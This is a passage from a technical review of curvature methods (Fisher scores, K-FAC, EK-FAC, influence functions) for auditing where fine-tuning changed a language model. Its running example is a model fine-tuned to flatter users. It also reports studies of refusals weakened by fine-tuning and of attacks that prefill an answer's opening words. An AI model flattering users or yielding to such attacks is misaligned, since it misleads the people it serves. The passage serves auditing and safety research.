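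Their best-performing signal, the shift in the distribution of Fisher values, shows where adaptation is still happening, not where it has already happened. Freezing a group halfway through training preserves all its changes up to that point. In SAM2-Tiny, large attention and feed-forward groups froze early, while some small normalisation groups stayed trainable much longer. The groups frozen early may still contain a large part of the final update.

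### Removing weights

Iurada and colleagues also tested removing weights from pretrained models. They computed the diagonal Fisher on one task, set the 10% of weights with the lowest values to zero, and measured accuracy on that task and on others. In the language model T5-Large, accuracy stayed between 98% and 102% of its original level, whichever task supplied the Fisher values. In the vision model ViT-B/32, it ranged from 85% to 118%. The worst results were for traffic signs, where accuracy fell to 91% of its original level even when the Fisher values came from traffic-sign data. A low Fisher value is thus a fairly good but imperfect sign that the model can do without a weight. The 10% share favours this result, because Iurada and colleagues chose it as the largest share that hardly affected the outputs on the task that supplied the Fisher values.

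Machine unlearning works at the other end of the ranking. It tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method that Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup introduced in 2023, computes each weight's diagonal Fisher twice, once on the unwanted data and once on the whole training set. If the first value is much larger than the second, the method shrinks the weight:

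θᵢ ← θᵢ × min(c · Fᵢᵢ(all data) / Fᵢᵢ(unwanted data), 1)

where c is a constant that the user sets. With c = 1 and Fisher values of 4 on the unwanted data and 0.2 overall, the weight shrinks to 5% of its value. Using a ratio spares the weights that matter for everything the model does. An auditor could do the same with prompts that contain bad arguments and a set of ordinary prompts.

However, dampening shrinks weights towards zero rather than towards their base-model values. It takes the weight that fine-tuning moved from 3 to 5 down to 0.25, which is further from 3 than it was before. An auditor who has the base model can shrink the update instead, which gives 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 3.1. Even if dampening stops the flattery, the cause may be damage to something flattery depends on, such as recognising that the user has made an argument. The same problem arises when the edit removes whole directions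 found with K-FAC instead of single weights.

### Restoring safety

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to repair this damage without losing what the model had learned. They fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and then changed the LoRA weights in the direction H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and H is the Hessian of the loss on the useful task. This direction has the same form as the natural gradient, with H in place of the Fisher matrix F. A step in this direction raises the loss on harmful text as much as possible for a given amount of damage to the task. They approximated H⁻¹ with L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from how the gradient changes between optimisation steps.

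The results for Llama-3.1 8B were:

| | Base | Fine-tuned | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Harmful responses when the attacker supplies the opening words | 47.4% | 78.4% | 63.0% |
| Loss on Dolly | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The correction beat three rival safety methods, the best of which left 8.1% of responses harmful, and kept most of the improvement on Dolly. This is impressive as a repair, but it is much weaker as evidence about where the damage happened, because the correction is a new change and doesn't return any selected weight to its base value. The second row suggests that the correction didn't simply undo the damage, since it closed only half of the gap between the fine-tuned model and the base model when an attacker wrote the first few words of the answer.

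Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves safety behaviour intact but shifts it to less influential parts of the parameter space. Their main evidence is that the losses of the base and fine-tuned models on harmful examples are highly correlated (0.995 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.55 on Dolly). But a shift that all examples share doesn't affect the correlation. If fine-tuning made every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, the model would be less safe, but the correlation would still be 1. A more direct test would restore the parts of the update with the highest Fisher scores on harmful prompts, and compare the result with restoring random parts of the same size. Scores that predict safety damage from the overlap between an update and sensitive directions need this test too.

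### Locating a fact and editing it

Research on factual knowledge gives reason for caution about using edits to confirm a location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. For the prompt "Paris is located in", this method adds noise to the model's representation of "Paris", which makes the answer "France" less likely. It then copies the activations from a run without noise into a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery means those layers carry information about the fact.

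They then tried to replace each fact with a false one. Their main editing method was ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a single weight matrix. They applied it at nine different layers and compared its success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13).

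This first comparison is less decisive than it looks because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from failures at that layer, which leaves little for tracing results to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing results added at most 3.2 percentage points. Their largest contributions came from an artificial task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to recover the correct answer from a noisy prompt. The study tested only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the relationship could be different for a behaviour like flattery.

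One reply is that locating and editing are different questions, and Hase and colleagues agree. Causal tracing shows where information about a fact travels when the model answers, while editing success shows where a change can override that information, and there may be many such places. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". On this view, their result doesn't refute causal tracing, but a successful edit at the predicted layer doesn't confirm the prediction either, because an edit at another layer might have worked just as well.

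Causal tracing measures the effect of activations, while Fisher scores measure sensitivity to weights, so the 3.2 points do not estimate how well Fisher scores would do. But the same problem affects tests that train only the selected weights. Like ROME, this training writes a new change into the model, and it can succeed in places the original fine-tuning never used. Fine-tuning succeeds at both ends of the Fisher ranking, which fits this explanation. Restoration is less vulnerable to the problem because it undoes the change that actually happened.

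The analysis by Hase and colleagues is also a good model for testing Fisher scores. They found that, for individual facts, causal tracing results did not match where editing worked well. Tracing had seemed to be a good way to choose layers because, averaged over many facts, it pointed to the early and middle layers, where editing worked well. An auditor could restore one layer at a time for many behaviours and check whether the Fisher score predicts the effect better than the layer's position alone. Pang and colleagues found that Fisher values tend to be highest in the early layers, so a rule that always picks those layers might do just as well.

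## Which weight directions does K-FAC separate?

Restoring a whole layer can show that the layer matters, but not which directions within it matter. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) lets us divide the layer more finely because it approximates each layer's Fisher block with two small matrices whose eigenvectors are easy to compute.

### Two small matrices per layer

A layer with weight matrix W turns its input activations a into outputs s = Wa. In this section, g is the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to s. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is gaᵀ, so the weight from input j to output i has the gradient gᵢaⱼ. This product is large only if input j is active and output i affects the prediction.

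Each entry of the layer's Fisher block is the average product of two such gradients:

E[gᵢaⱼ · gₖaₗ] = E[gᵢgₖ · aⱼaₗ] ≈ E[gᵢgₖ] · E[aⱼaₗ]

The last step, which replaces the average of a product with a product of averages, is the approximation that Martens and Grosse (2015) use in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*. For the whole block, it gives

F_W ≈ G ⊗ A, with G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]

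The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of G by the whole matrix A. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while G and A together have about 34 million.

Martens and Grosse write A ⊗ G because they list the entries of W column by column. According to Dangel and colleagues, most papers do the same, but most code lists them row by row. In a square layer, an auditor who mixes up the two conventions can swap A and G without getting an error message.

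### What the approximation leaves out

K-FAC usually treats each layer separately, which drops the cross terms between layers. Martens and Grosse justify this by showing that the inverse of the Fisher matrix was roughly block-diagonal in a small network, although the Fisher matrix itself was not. Their justification therefore applies to natural gradients, which use the inverse, but not to the score ½ΔᵀFΔ, which uses the Fisher matrix F itself.

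The other assumption is that a layer's activations are independent of its output gradients. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" that is unlikely to hold exactly in any realistic case, though they found it fairly accurate in practice.

K-FAC's assumption that activations and gradients are independent can fail badly for rare behaviours. For example, an input activation might be 10 and an output gradient 1 at one token in 100, with both zero at every other token. The true Fisher entry for the weight between them is 0.01 × 10² × 1² = 1. K-FAC multiplies the average squared activation, 1, by the average squared gradient, 0.01, and gets 0.01. This estimate is a hundred times too low because the activation and gradient are nonzero only at the same tokens.

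EK-FAC corrects this kind of error in part. Let uᵢ be the eigenvectors of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and vⱼ those of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ. Each eigenvector of G ⊗ A corresponds to a matrix uᵢvⱼᵀ, which reads the direction vⱼ from the layer's input and writes the direction uᵢ to its output. K-FAC gives it the eigenvalue λᵢμⱼ. EK-FAC keeps the same directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one:

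sᵢⱼ = E[(uᵢᵀg)² (vⱼᵀa)²]

In the example with one weight, this recovers the correct value of 1. It requires storing one more number per weight, or another 16.8 million for the 4,096 by 4,096 layer. George, Laurent and colleagues prove in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) that EK-FAC approximates the true block at least as well as K-FAC, measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. They also note that this doesn't guarantee a better natural gradient. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions even when they are badly chosen, and it still omits the cross terms between them.

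### Scoring an update

To score a layer's update ΔW, the auditor first expresses it in the new directions, as C = U_Gᵀ ΔW U_A, where the columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors of G and A. The score is then

½ Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ²

For EK-FAC, sᵢⱼ replaces λᵢμⱼ. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where A = diag(4, 1), G = diag(3, 0.5) and ΔW = [[0.1, 0.2], [0.3, 0.4]]. Both matrices are diagonal, so the directions are simply the four weights:

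| Output | Input | λᵢμⱼ | Change | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The total is 0.25 nats, and the weight that changed most contributes the least to it. In a real layer, G and A have large off-diagonal entries, so each row would correspond to a direction that combines many weights.

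K-FAC is useful for dividing the layer's total among weight directions. An auditor doesn't need it for the total itself, which a linearised forward pass gives without the independence assumption. If K-FAC's shares add up to far more or less than this measured total, the auditor has reason to distrust them.

In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) apply a formula of this kind to fine-tuning updates. They fine-tuned an image model separately on eight classification tasks, penalising each update for its K-FAC score on the other seven, and then added all eight updates to one model. Their G measures squared changes in the model's final representation instead of KL divergence. For the smallest model, average accuracy was 76.7% without a penalty, 80.1% with a diagonal matrix and 85.8% with K-FAC,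 compared with 90.9% for eight separate models. Between 128 and 256 examples per task were enough to estimate the matrices.

The gain over the diagonal suggests that cross terms within a layer matter for real updates. It is only indirect evidence about attribution, because Benzing's experiments showed that a good penalty can come from a poor attribution score. The training also used a linearised model, which removes the errors that large steps cause.

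### Removing low-curvature directions from a language model

The most detailed study of what K-FAC directions do in a language model is about memorisation, and it edits the model's weights rather than an update. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) computed G and A for the feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text, with outputs drawn from the model. They then compared activations on passages the model could recite with activations on ordinary text. At layer 22, recited passages activated the lower half of the input directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly.

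They next removed the low-curvature directions. They wrote each weight matrix W as C = U_Gᵀ W U_A, ranked the entries of C by λᵢμⱼ, kept the highest-ranked entries until their λᵢμⱼ values summed to 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. If the table above described a whole layer, the total would be 17.5 and the first direction alone would account for 12, so this rule would delete the other three. The ranking measures sensitivity and does not depend on the size of the weights. They applied this procedure to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25.

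To measure recitation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of a passage from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested historical quotations, withholding the last eight tokens. They compared K-FAC with two other edits. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, without using activations or gradients.

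| Model and edit | Training text recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| 1B, original | 98.5 | 98.5 | 23.19 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8 | 27.7 | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2 | 39.6 | 26.94 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0 | 57.0 | 25.41 |

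Nobody used the quotations to tune any of the edits, so the fall from 99.9% to 16.1% shows that the K-FAC edit affects memorised text in general. The edit also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84, an extra 0.18 nats of loss per token.

The harm was uneven. This is how much of its original accuracy the 7B model kept after the K-FAC edit:

| Task | Accuracy kept |
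|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |

In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on companies and their chief executives, but hardly changed on countries and their largest cities. The pattern for reasoning has exceptions outside the selected benchmarks. For example, accuracy on a set of navigation puzzles fell from 70.8% to 62.4%.

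Merullo and colleagues don't claim to know why arithmetic gets worse. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that it uses on few texts. Either could produce a low eigenvalue, so an auditor who finds part of an update in low-curvature directions can't conclude that the model memorised something.

### Does the edit need curvature?

The SVD results count against the idea that curvature is what separates memorised text. On the 7B model, K-FAC and SVD differ by only about two training passages and seven quotations. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions of a weight matrix may happen to line up with the leading eigenvectors of A, but they didn't test this. The best SVD edit they found was in layer 21, so the comparison is between two separately tuned edits, not two ways of dividing the same matrix.

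K-FAC outperforms SVD more clearly in other tests. On the 1B model, it left 27.7% of quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for SVD. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. Both edits reduced the share of these images given their memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier gave the true label for 66.5% of them after the K-FAC edit, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and to 67.8% with SVD. Using curvature therefore seems to help, but how much depends on the model, so plain SVD on ΔW is a useful baseline when using K-FAC to divide an update.

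The choice of layers also weakens the claim that the method needs no labels. Merullo and colleagues tried many layers and thresholds, and used 500 memorised passages to pick the best. The reported results come from other passages, so the selection doesn't invalidate them. But they needed examples of memorised text to know which layers to edit, and an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no such examples.

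### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier research measured curvature for one example at a time and associated high curvature with memorisation, which seems to contradict these results. If a model has memorised a passage exactly, a small disturbance can stop it from reproducing the passage, so the loss on that passage rises steeply. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same idea to image generators, using curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights.

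Merullo and colleagues reconcile the two findings by averaging curvature over examples. Suppose a model has memorised 10,000 examples, each through its own direction, which has curvature 100 for that example and zero for the others. Another direction supports grammar and has curvature 1 for every example. The average curvature is then 100 / 10,000 = 0.01 for each memorised direction and 1 for the grammar direction. A memorised direction is therefore 100 times sharper than the grammar direction for its own example but 100 times flatter on average.

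Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, using networks small enough to compute the exact Fisher block for each layer. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to 50,000 photographs and trained a classifier until it fitted them all. They kept only the leading eigenvectors in one layer. In the first layer, about 45 were enough for nearly full accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as they kept more eigenvectors, so no cutoff separated the photographs from the noise.

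The result also depended on which images they used to compute F. In another experiment, they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they edited all the layers together, the leading eigenvectors favoured the true task only if they computed F from correctly labelled photographs. Including the mislabelled ones removed the separation, even though F uses the model's own outputs and not the labels. So if an auditor adds examples of a behaviour to the sample, its directions can move up the ranking.

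One of their tests counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which every memorised example has its own direction. They computed F for a single noise image and deleted its nine leading directions from the weights. Accuracy on all the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, so these images must share directions. Accuracy on new photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. For mislabelled photographs, the same procedure left 99.8% of the memorised labels intact, which fits the explanation much better.

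Bernstein and colleagues also show mathematically why useful information can end up among the low-curvature directions. Their linear model has a few useful features and d features of pure noise, each noise feature with variance 1. With n examples, and n much larger than the number of useful features, a useful feature can be distinguished from the noise only if its variance is above about 1 + √(d/n). For 100 noise features and 400 examples, the threshold is 1.5. Below it, the eigenvectors mix useful features with noise, so any cutoff discards some of both. Arithmetic in OLMo-2 may be an example, but nobody has shown this.

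Small transformers gave a similar result in only one layer. Bernstein and colleagues trained them to infer a rule from examples in the prompt, but models trained on too few rules memorised those rules instead. Keeping only the leading directions in the second of three feed-forward layers recovered about half of the lost ability to infer new rules. The same edit to any other layer made the models worse.

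All of these edits delete parts of the weights. That can be too large a change for the quadratic approximation to be accurate, so removing a direction with a low eigenvalue isn't guaranteed to be harmless.

### Where a new behaviour might be

The work on memorisation suggests that a narrow behaviour added by fine-tuning may lie mostly in weight directions that have low curvature in a general-purpose Fisher matrix. Few ordinary texts contain a user defending a bad argument. If the flattering model responds to such users through directions that little else uses, those directions will have low curvature averaged over Wikipedia, even if their curvature is high on the relevant prompts. But fine-tuning might instead have strengthened a general tendency to agree, which many conversations use, and the directions involved could then have high curvature in the general-purpose matrix. Merullo and colleagues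 edited a pretrained model, so their results don't show which is true.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, show that low-curvature directions have room for new knowledge. They computed K-FAC matrices on Wikipedia text for five layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned those layers on 3,000 new facts. At each step, they removed the part of the gradient that lay along the high-curvature directions. They compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning:

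| Test | Original (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Low-curvature directions only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts, with a question-answering context | 2.1 | 46.8 | 80.5 |
| New facts, without it | 2.9 | 9.9 | 57.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.5 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.5 | 50.0 | 76.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.3 | 45.0 | 67.9 |

The restricted update taught more facts with far less damage. Even 100 Wikipedia samples protected most general abilities. In a small image classifier, where Ikram and colleagues could compute the exact Gauss-Newton matrix, K-FAC and EK-FAC gave nearly the same trade-off between old and new skills. Using the input activations without the gradients did worse.

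However, the method forces the update into low-curvature directions, so its success doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning updates lie there. The damage in the middle column suggests that ordinary fine-tuning also substantially changes directions that general abilities depend on. Similarly, Porrello and colleagues found that an update for one image task had almost no effect on inputs from other tasks when they used their penalty, but the separation was much less clear without it.

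Papers on how to initialise LoRA disagree about which directions to use. *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) starts training in directions with low Fisher values, to limit the initial rise in loss. *TaRA* (2026) argues for the dominant curvature directions, citing evidence that gradient descent mostly moves within the small subspace they span. Both papers, like *CrispEdit*, propose where to put an update.

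Nobody appears to have tested the inference by splitting a finished update into high- and low-curvature parts, undoing each part and measuring the model's behaviour. Such a test would need a random update for comparison, because a small fraction of the directions in a large layer can hold most of the curvature. Almost any update, even pure noise, will then have most of its length in the low-curvature part.

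## Can K-FAC influence functions explain a behaviour acquired in fine-tuning?

An auditor who cannot tell from the weights where a behaviour lies can look for its source in the fine-tuning data. Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if an example counted more or less in training. This requires inverting a matrix the size of F, which K-FAC makes practical. In experiments, influence functions often identify the examples responsible for a behaviour, though methods that need less compute sometimes work just as well. The value of influence functions for locating weight changes is much less certain. The calculation predicts a change in the weights as an intermediate step, but nobody appears to have compared that prediction with a real update.

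### From one example to a behaviour

Fine-tuning lowers the average loss J(θ) over N examples. Suppose it has reached a minimum, and we give one example z a small extra weight ε. The new minimum θ(ε) satisfies

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L_z(θ(ε)) = 0

where L_z is the loss on z. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

Hθ′(0) + g_z = 0, so θ′(0) = −H⁻¹g_z

where H is the Hessian of J and g_z is the gradient of L_z. Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N. The predicted shift in the weights is therefore

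s_z = (1/N) H⁻¹g_z

The last step projects this shift on the behaviour. Let b be the auditor's measure of flattery from before (the log-probability of praise minus that of criticism), and let g_b be its gradient. Removing z should change b by about

g_bᵀs_z = (1/N) g_bᵀH⁻¹g_z

Examples that taught the model to flatter have negative values, because removing them lowers b.

The formula is easy to check on the mean of 100 numbers, which minimises the average squared distance to them. Dropping a number that is 10 below the mean raises the mean by 10/99, or 0.101, and the formula gives 0.100.

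For a language model, H is too large to invert and may have negative eigenvalues. Researchers usually replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals F for these models, and approximate F with K-FAC or EK-FAC. The influence of z is then the inner product of g_z with an approximate natural gradient of b. The auditor computes the natural gradient once for each behaviour and needs one gradient per training example.

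### The weight shift in the middle

An influence function outputs one number per training example, so it ranks examples rather than weights. But the intermediate shift s_z has an entry for every weight, so an auditor could add up the shifts for a group of suspicious examples and see how much of the predicted change falls in each layer.

At a minimum of J, the examples' gradients sum to zero, so their shifts also sum to zero rather than to the weight update Δ. Giving every example 10% more weight, for instance, leaves the minimum where it was. A predicted shift corresponds to the difference between two fine-tuned models, one trained with the suspicious examples and one without. The auditor could check layer by layer whether this difference points in the predicted direction, and use runs that differ only in their random seed to measure the noise. The evaluations below test the ranking of examples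 or the predicted change in behaviour, but none of them includes this comparison.

The layer shares also depend on a simplification. K-FAC drops the coupling between layers, so each layer's share of the influence comes from its own gradients and its own block of F, and these shares add up exactly to the total. With the full matrix, the shift in one layer also depends on gradients in the others. Take the earlier two-weight example, with one weight in each layer and

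F = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

If b depends only on the first weight and the loss on z only on the second, then g_b = (1, 0) and g_z = (0, 1). K-FAC then gives z no influence on b, but the full calculation gives g_bᵀF⁻¹g_z = −4.74, because when the second weight moves, the first moves the other way, which keeps the remaining outputs in place.

### Damping

Inverting F gives the most weight to the directions with the least curvature. Suppose F has curvature 10 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and g_b and g_z each have a component of 1 along both. The two directions contribute 1/10 = 0.1 and 1/0.01 = 100 to g_bᵀF⁻¹g_z, so nearly all the influence comes from the second, which barely affects the model's outputs. A Fisher score instead multiplies half the curvature by the squared weight change, so a change of 1 along each direction would contribute 5 and 0.005.

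Low curvatures are also the hardest to estimate, and some are zero. Damping limits the problem by adding a constant λ to every eigenvalue before inverting:

| Damping λ | Contribution at curvature 10 | Contribution at curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Damping of 0.1 hardly affects the steep direction but removes about 91% of the flat direction's contribution. If λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the ranking is the same as for the plain product g_bᵀg_z, which uses no curvature. Kreer and colleagues point out that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared distance from the trained weights, so it also changes what the influence function measures.

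Some methods add damping that the user didn't choose. Iterative solvers approach F⁻¹g_b in small steps and converge first along steep directions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping a common solver after J steps of size α acts like extra damping of about 1/(αJ). In the example, after 200 steps of size 0.05 with no explicit damping, the flat direction's contribution would reach only 9.5 of its full 100.

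### When training has not converged

The derivation assumed that fine-tuning had reached a minimum, but developers often stop after one or a few passes through the data. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that practical influence estimates often resemble a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response, according to the summary in *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025). For a language model, this is the result of taking the finished model and changing the weight on z, while penalising both KL divergence from its current outputs on the training inputs and distance from its current weights.

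The same formula comes out. For a small shift s, the two penalties are ½sᵀFs and ½λ‖s‖², and the extra weight on z adds εg_zᵀs. Setting the gradient of the sum to zero gives

s = −ε(F + λI)⁻¹g_z

which is the damped influence function, and no step required a minimum. The estimate therefore describes a small adjustment to the finished model. If an early batch of flattering examples started a habit that later examples reinforced, the adjustment could be tiny even though fine-tuning without that batch would have produced a different model.

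Unrolled differentiation avoids this problem by following an example's effect through the steps of training. It needs checkpoints saved along the way, which an auditor with only the weights from before and after fine-tuning does not have.

### Tests against retraining

The most direct test of an influence function is to remove training data and retrain. Hong and colleagues did this with small networks that classify handwritten digits, using 1,617 of a dataset's 1,797 images for training. They drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 networks on each half, or 5,000 networks for each combination of network shape and training length. For each half, they added up the influences of its examples to predict the loss on a test image. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured losses.

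More accurate matrices gave higher scores. The exact Hessian scored highest, with the Gauss-Newton matrix close behind. The Gauss-Newton matrix without coupling between layers ranked third, EK-FAC fourth and K-FAC fifth. The differences narrowed as the networks approached convergence.

Hong and colleagues also measured how much each simplification added to the total error in the inverse, and how much it lowered the LDS. These are the results for networks with eight layers, as percentages of the total difference between the exact Hessian and K-FAC:

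| Simplification | Error after 10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs | Fall in LDS after 10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4 / 3 / 0 | 72 / 19 / 5 |
| Drop coupling between layers | 7 / 13 / 8 | 13 / 26 / 47 |
| Use K-FAC's directions (EK-FAC) | 30 / 27 / 51 | −2 / 30 / 9 |
| Leave K-FAC's eigenvalues uncorrected | 60 / 58 / 41 | 18 / 24 / 39 |

The abstract attributes "the majority of the error and influence loss" to the uncorrected eigenvalues. That holds for the error at two of the three training lengths, where they account for about 60%. It doesn't hold for the LDS, where they account for 18% to 39% of the fall here and less than half in every other setting. In the longest-trained networks, at 1,000 epochs, dropping the coupling between layers caused only 8% of the error but 47% of the fall in LDS, more than any other simplification. This is a problem for anyone who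 wants to divide influence among layers, because dropping that coupling is what makes the layers' shares add up.

Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, accounts for the coupling between layers. It starts from the EK-FAC answer and multiplies it by the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, estimated from batches of data. If EK-FAC were exact, the product would equal g_b. ASTRA computes the difference between the two, uses EK-FAC to turn it into a correction, and repeats this a few hundred times. The result still has a part in every layer, but each part now includes that layer's adjustments for changes in other layers.

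In tests that included GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, ASTRA outperformed EK-FAC in almost every setting. ASTRA's LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over models trained with different random seeds often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was for an image classifier with convolution layers, where EK-FAC scored 0.25 and ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutions, so there is no reason to expect such a large gain in a language model.

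Wang and colleagues also tested which directions are useful for prediction. In two small image classifiers, they kept only the solution's components in high-curvature directions, and the LDS fell. The flat directions therefore matter in practice as well as in the formula, and an auditor who keeps only the leading eigenvectors of F would make influence functions less predictive.

### Finding the relevant sentences

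In a different test, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical phenomenon. If only the model trained on all the data preferred a correct test sentence to an incorrect one, it had presumably learned the difference from the removed sentences, so an influence function should rank those sentences highly.

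For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself" versus "the boy hurt herself") from 75% to 50%. Accuracy on phrases with "there are" fell only from 98% to 91%, perhaps because the filter missed some examples.

The study compared three methods. GradSim measures the similarity of gradients without using curvature. TrackStar uses a compressed version of the empirical Fisher and gives less weight to gradient directions that dominate the test sentences. K-FAC approximates the Fisher using outputs sampled from the model. K-FAC found the most relevant sentences for all four grammatical phenomena. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, and GradSim was consistently weakest.

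Success varied widely between phenomena. For "there are", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the target phenomenon, but for reflexive pronouns at most 30% did, compared with 100% for a keyword search. Many of the apparent misses were relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself".

For facts, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both of the relevant names, such as Paris and France. The test is weaker here because the supporting sentences that were removed may not be the ones the method should rank highest. Removing them lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the models must have learned most of these facts in some other way, or guessed them.

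A finding by Sindlinger and colleagues supports the choice of b for the flattering model. They got their main results by subtracting a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version of a test sentence from its influence on the correct version. For reflexive pronouns and for words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, influence on the correct version alone was not enough. An auditor who measured only the log-probability of praise might similarly retrieve examples about whatever the user was discussing.

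### Does correcting the eigenvalues help?

Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues. On a reduced sample of 500,000 sentences with damping of 0.1, these were the percentages of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the target:

| Phenomenon | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 37.6 | 37.3 |
| "There are" | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Word order in questions | 48.1 | 48.1 |
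| Words that need a negation | 49.1 | 48.8 |

The two sets of influence scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found that the uncorrected eigenvalues were a major source of error.

Damping could explain much of the disagreement. If a direction has a true curvature of 0.01 and K-FAC estimates it as 0.001, its contribution is 1,000 instead of 100 without damping, but 9.9 instead of 9.1 with damping of 0.1. Hong and colleagues used no damping and only discarded eigenvalues below 0.0001, so errors in small eigenvalues affected their results more than they would have with damping. Nobody has tested this explanation by repeating one of the experiments with the other's settings.

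The two studies also measured different outcomes. Hong and colleagues predicted the results of retraining by adding up influences, so the size of each influence matters. Sindlinger and colleagues looked for relevant sentences, which only need to rank near the top, and they also rescaled every gradient to the same length. A correction could easily improve the predictions without changing the ten highest-ranked sentences.

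An auditor who uses heavy damping and only wants a list of examples can probably skip the eigenvalue correction. The correction matters more when scoring an update with ½ΔᵀFΔ, which has no damping to reduce the effect of errors in the eigenvalues.

Both studies trained models from scratch. The case for using curvature at all is weaker in fine-tuning. Sindlinger and colleagues cite experiments by Jaburi and colleagues in which replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix often worked as well as EK-FAC.

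### Sampling the weights

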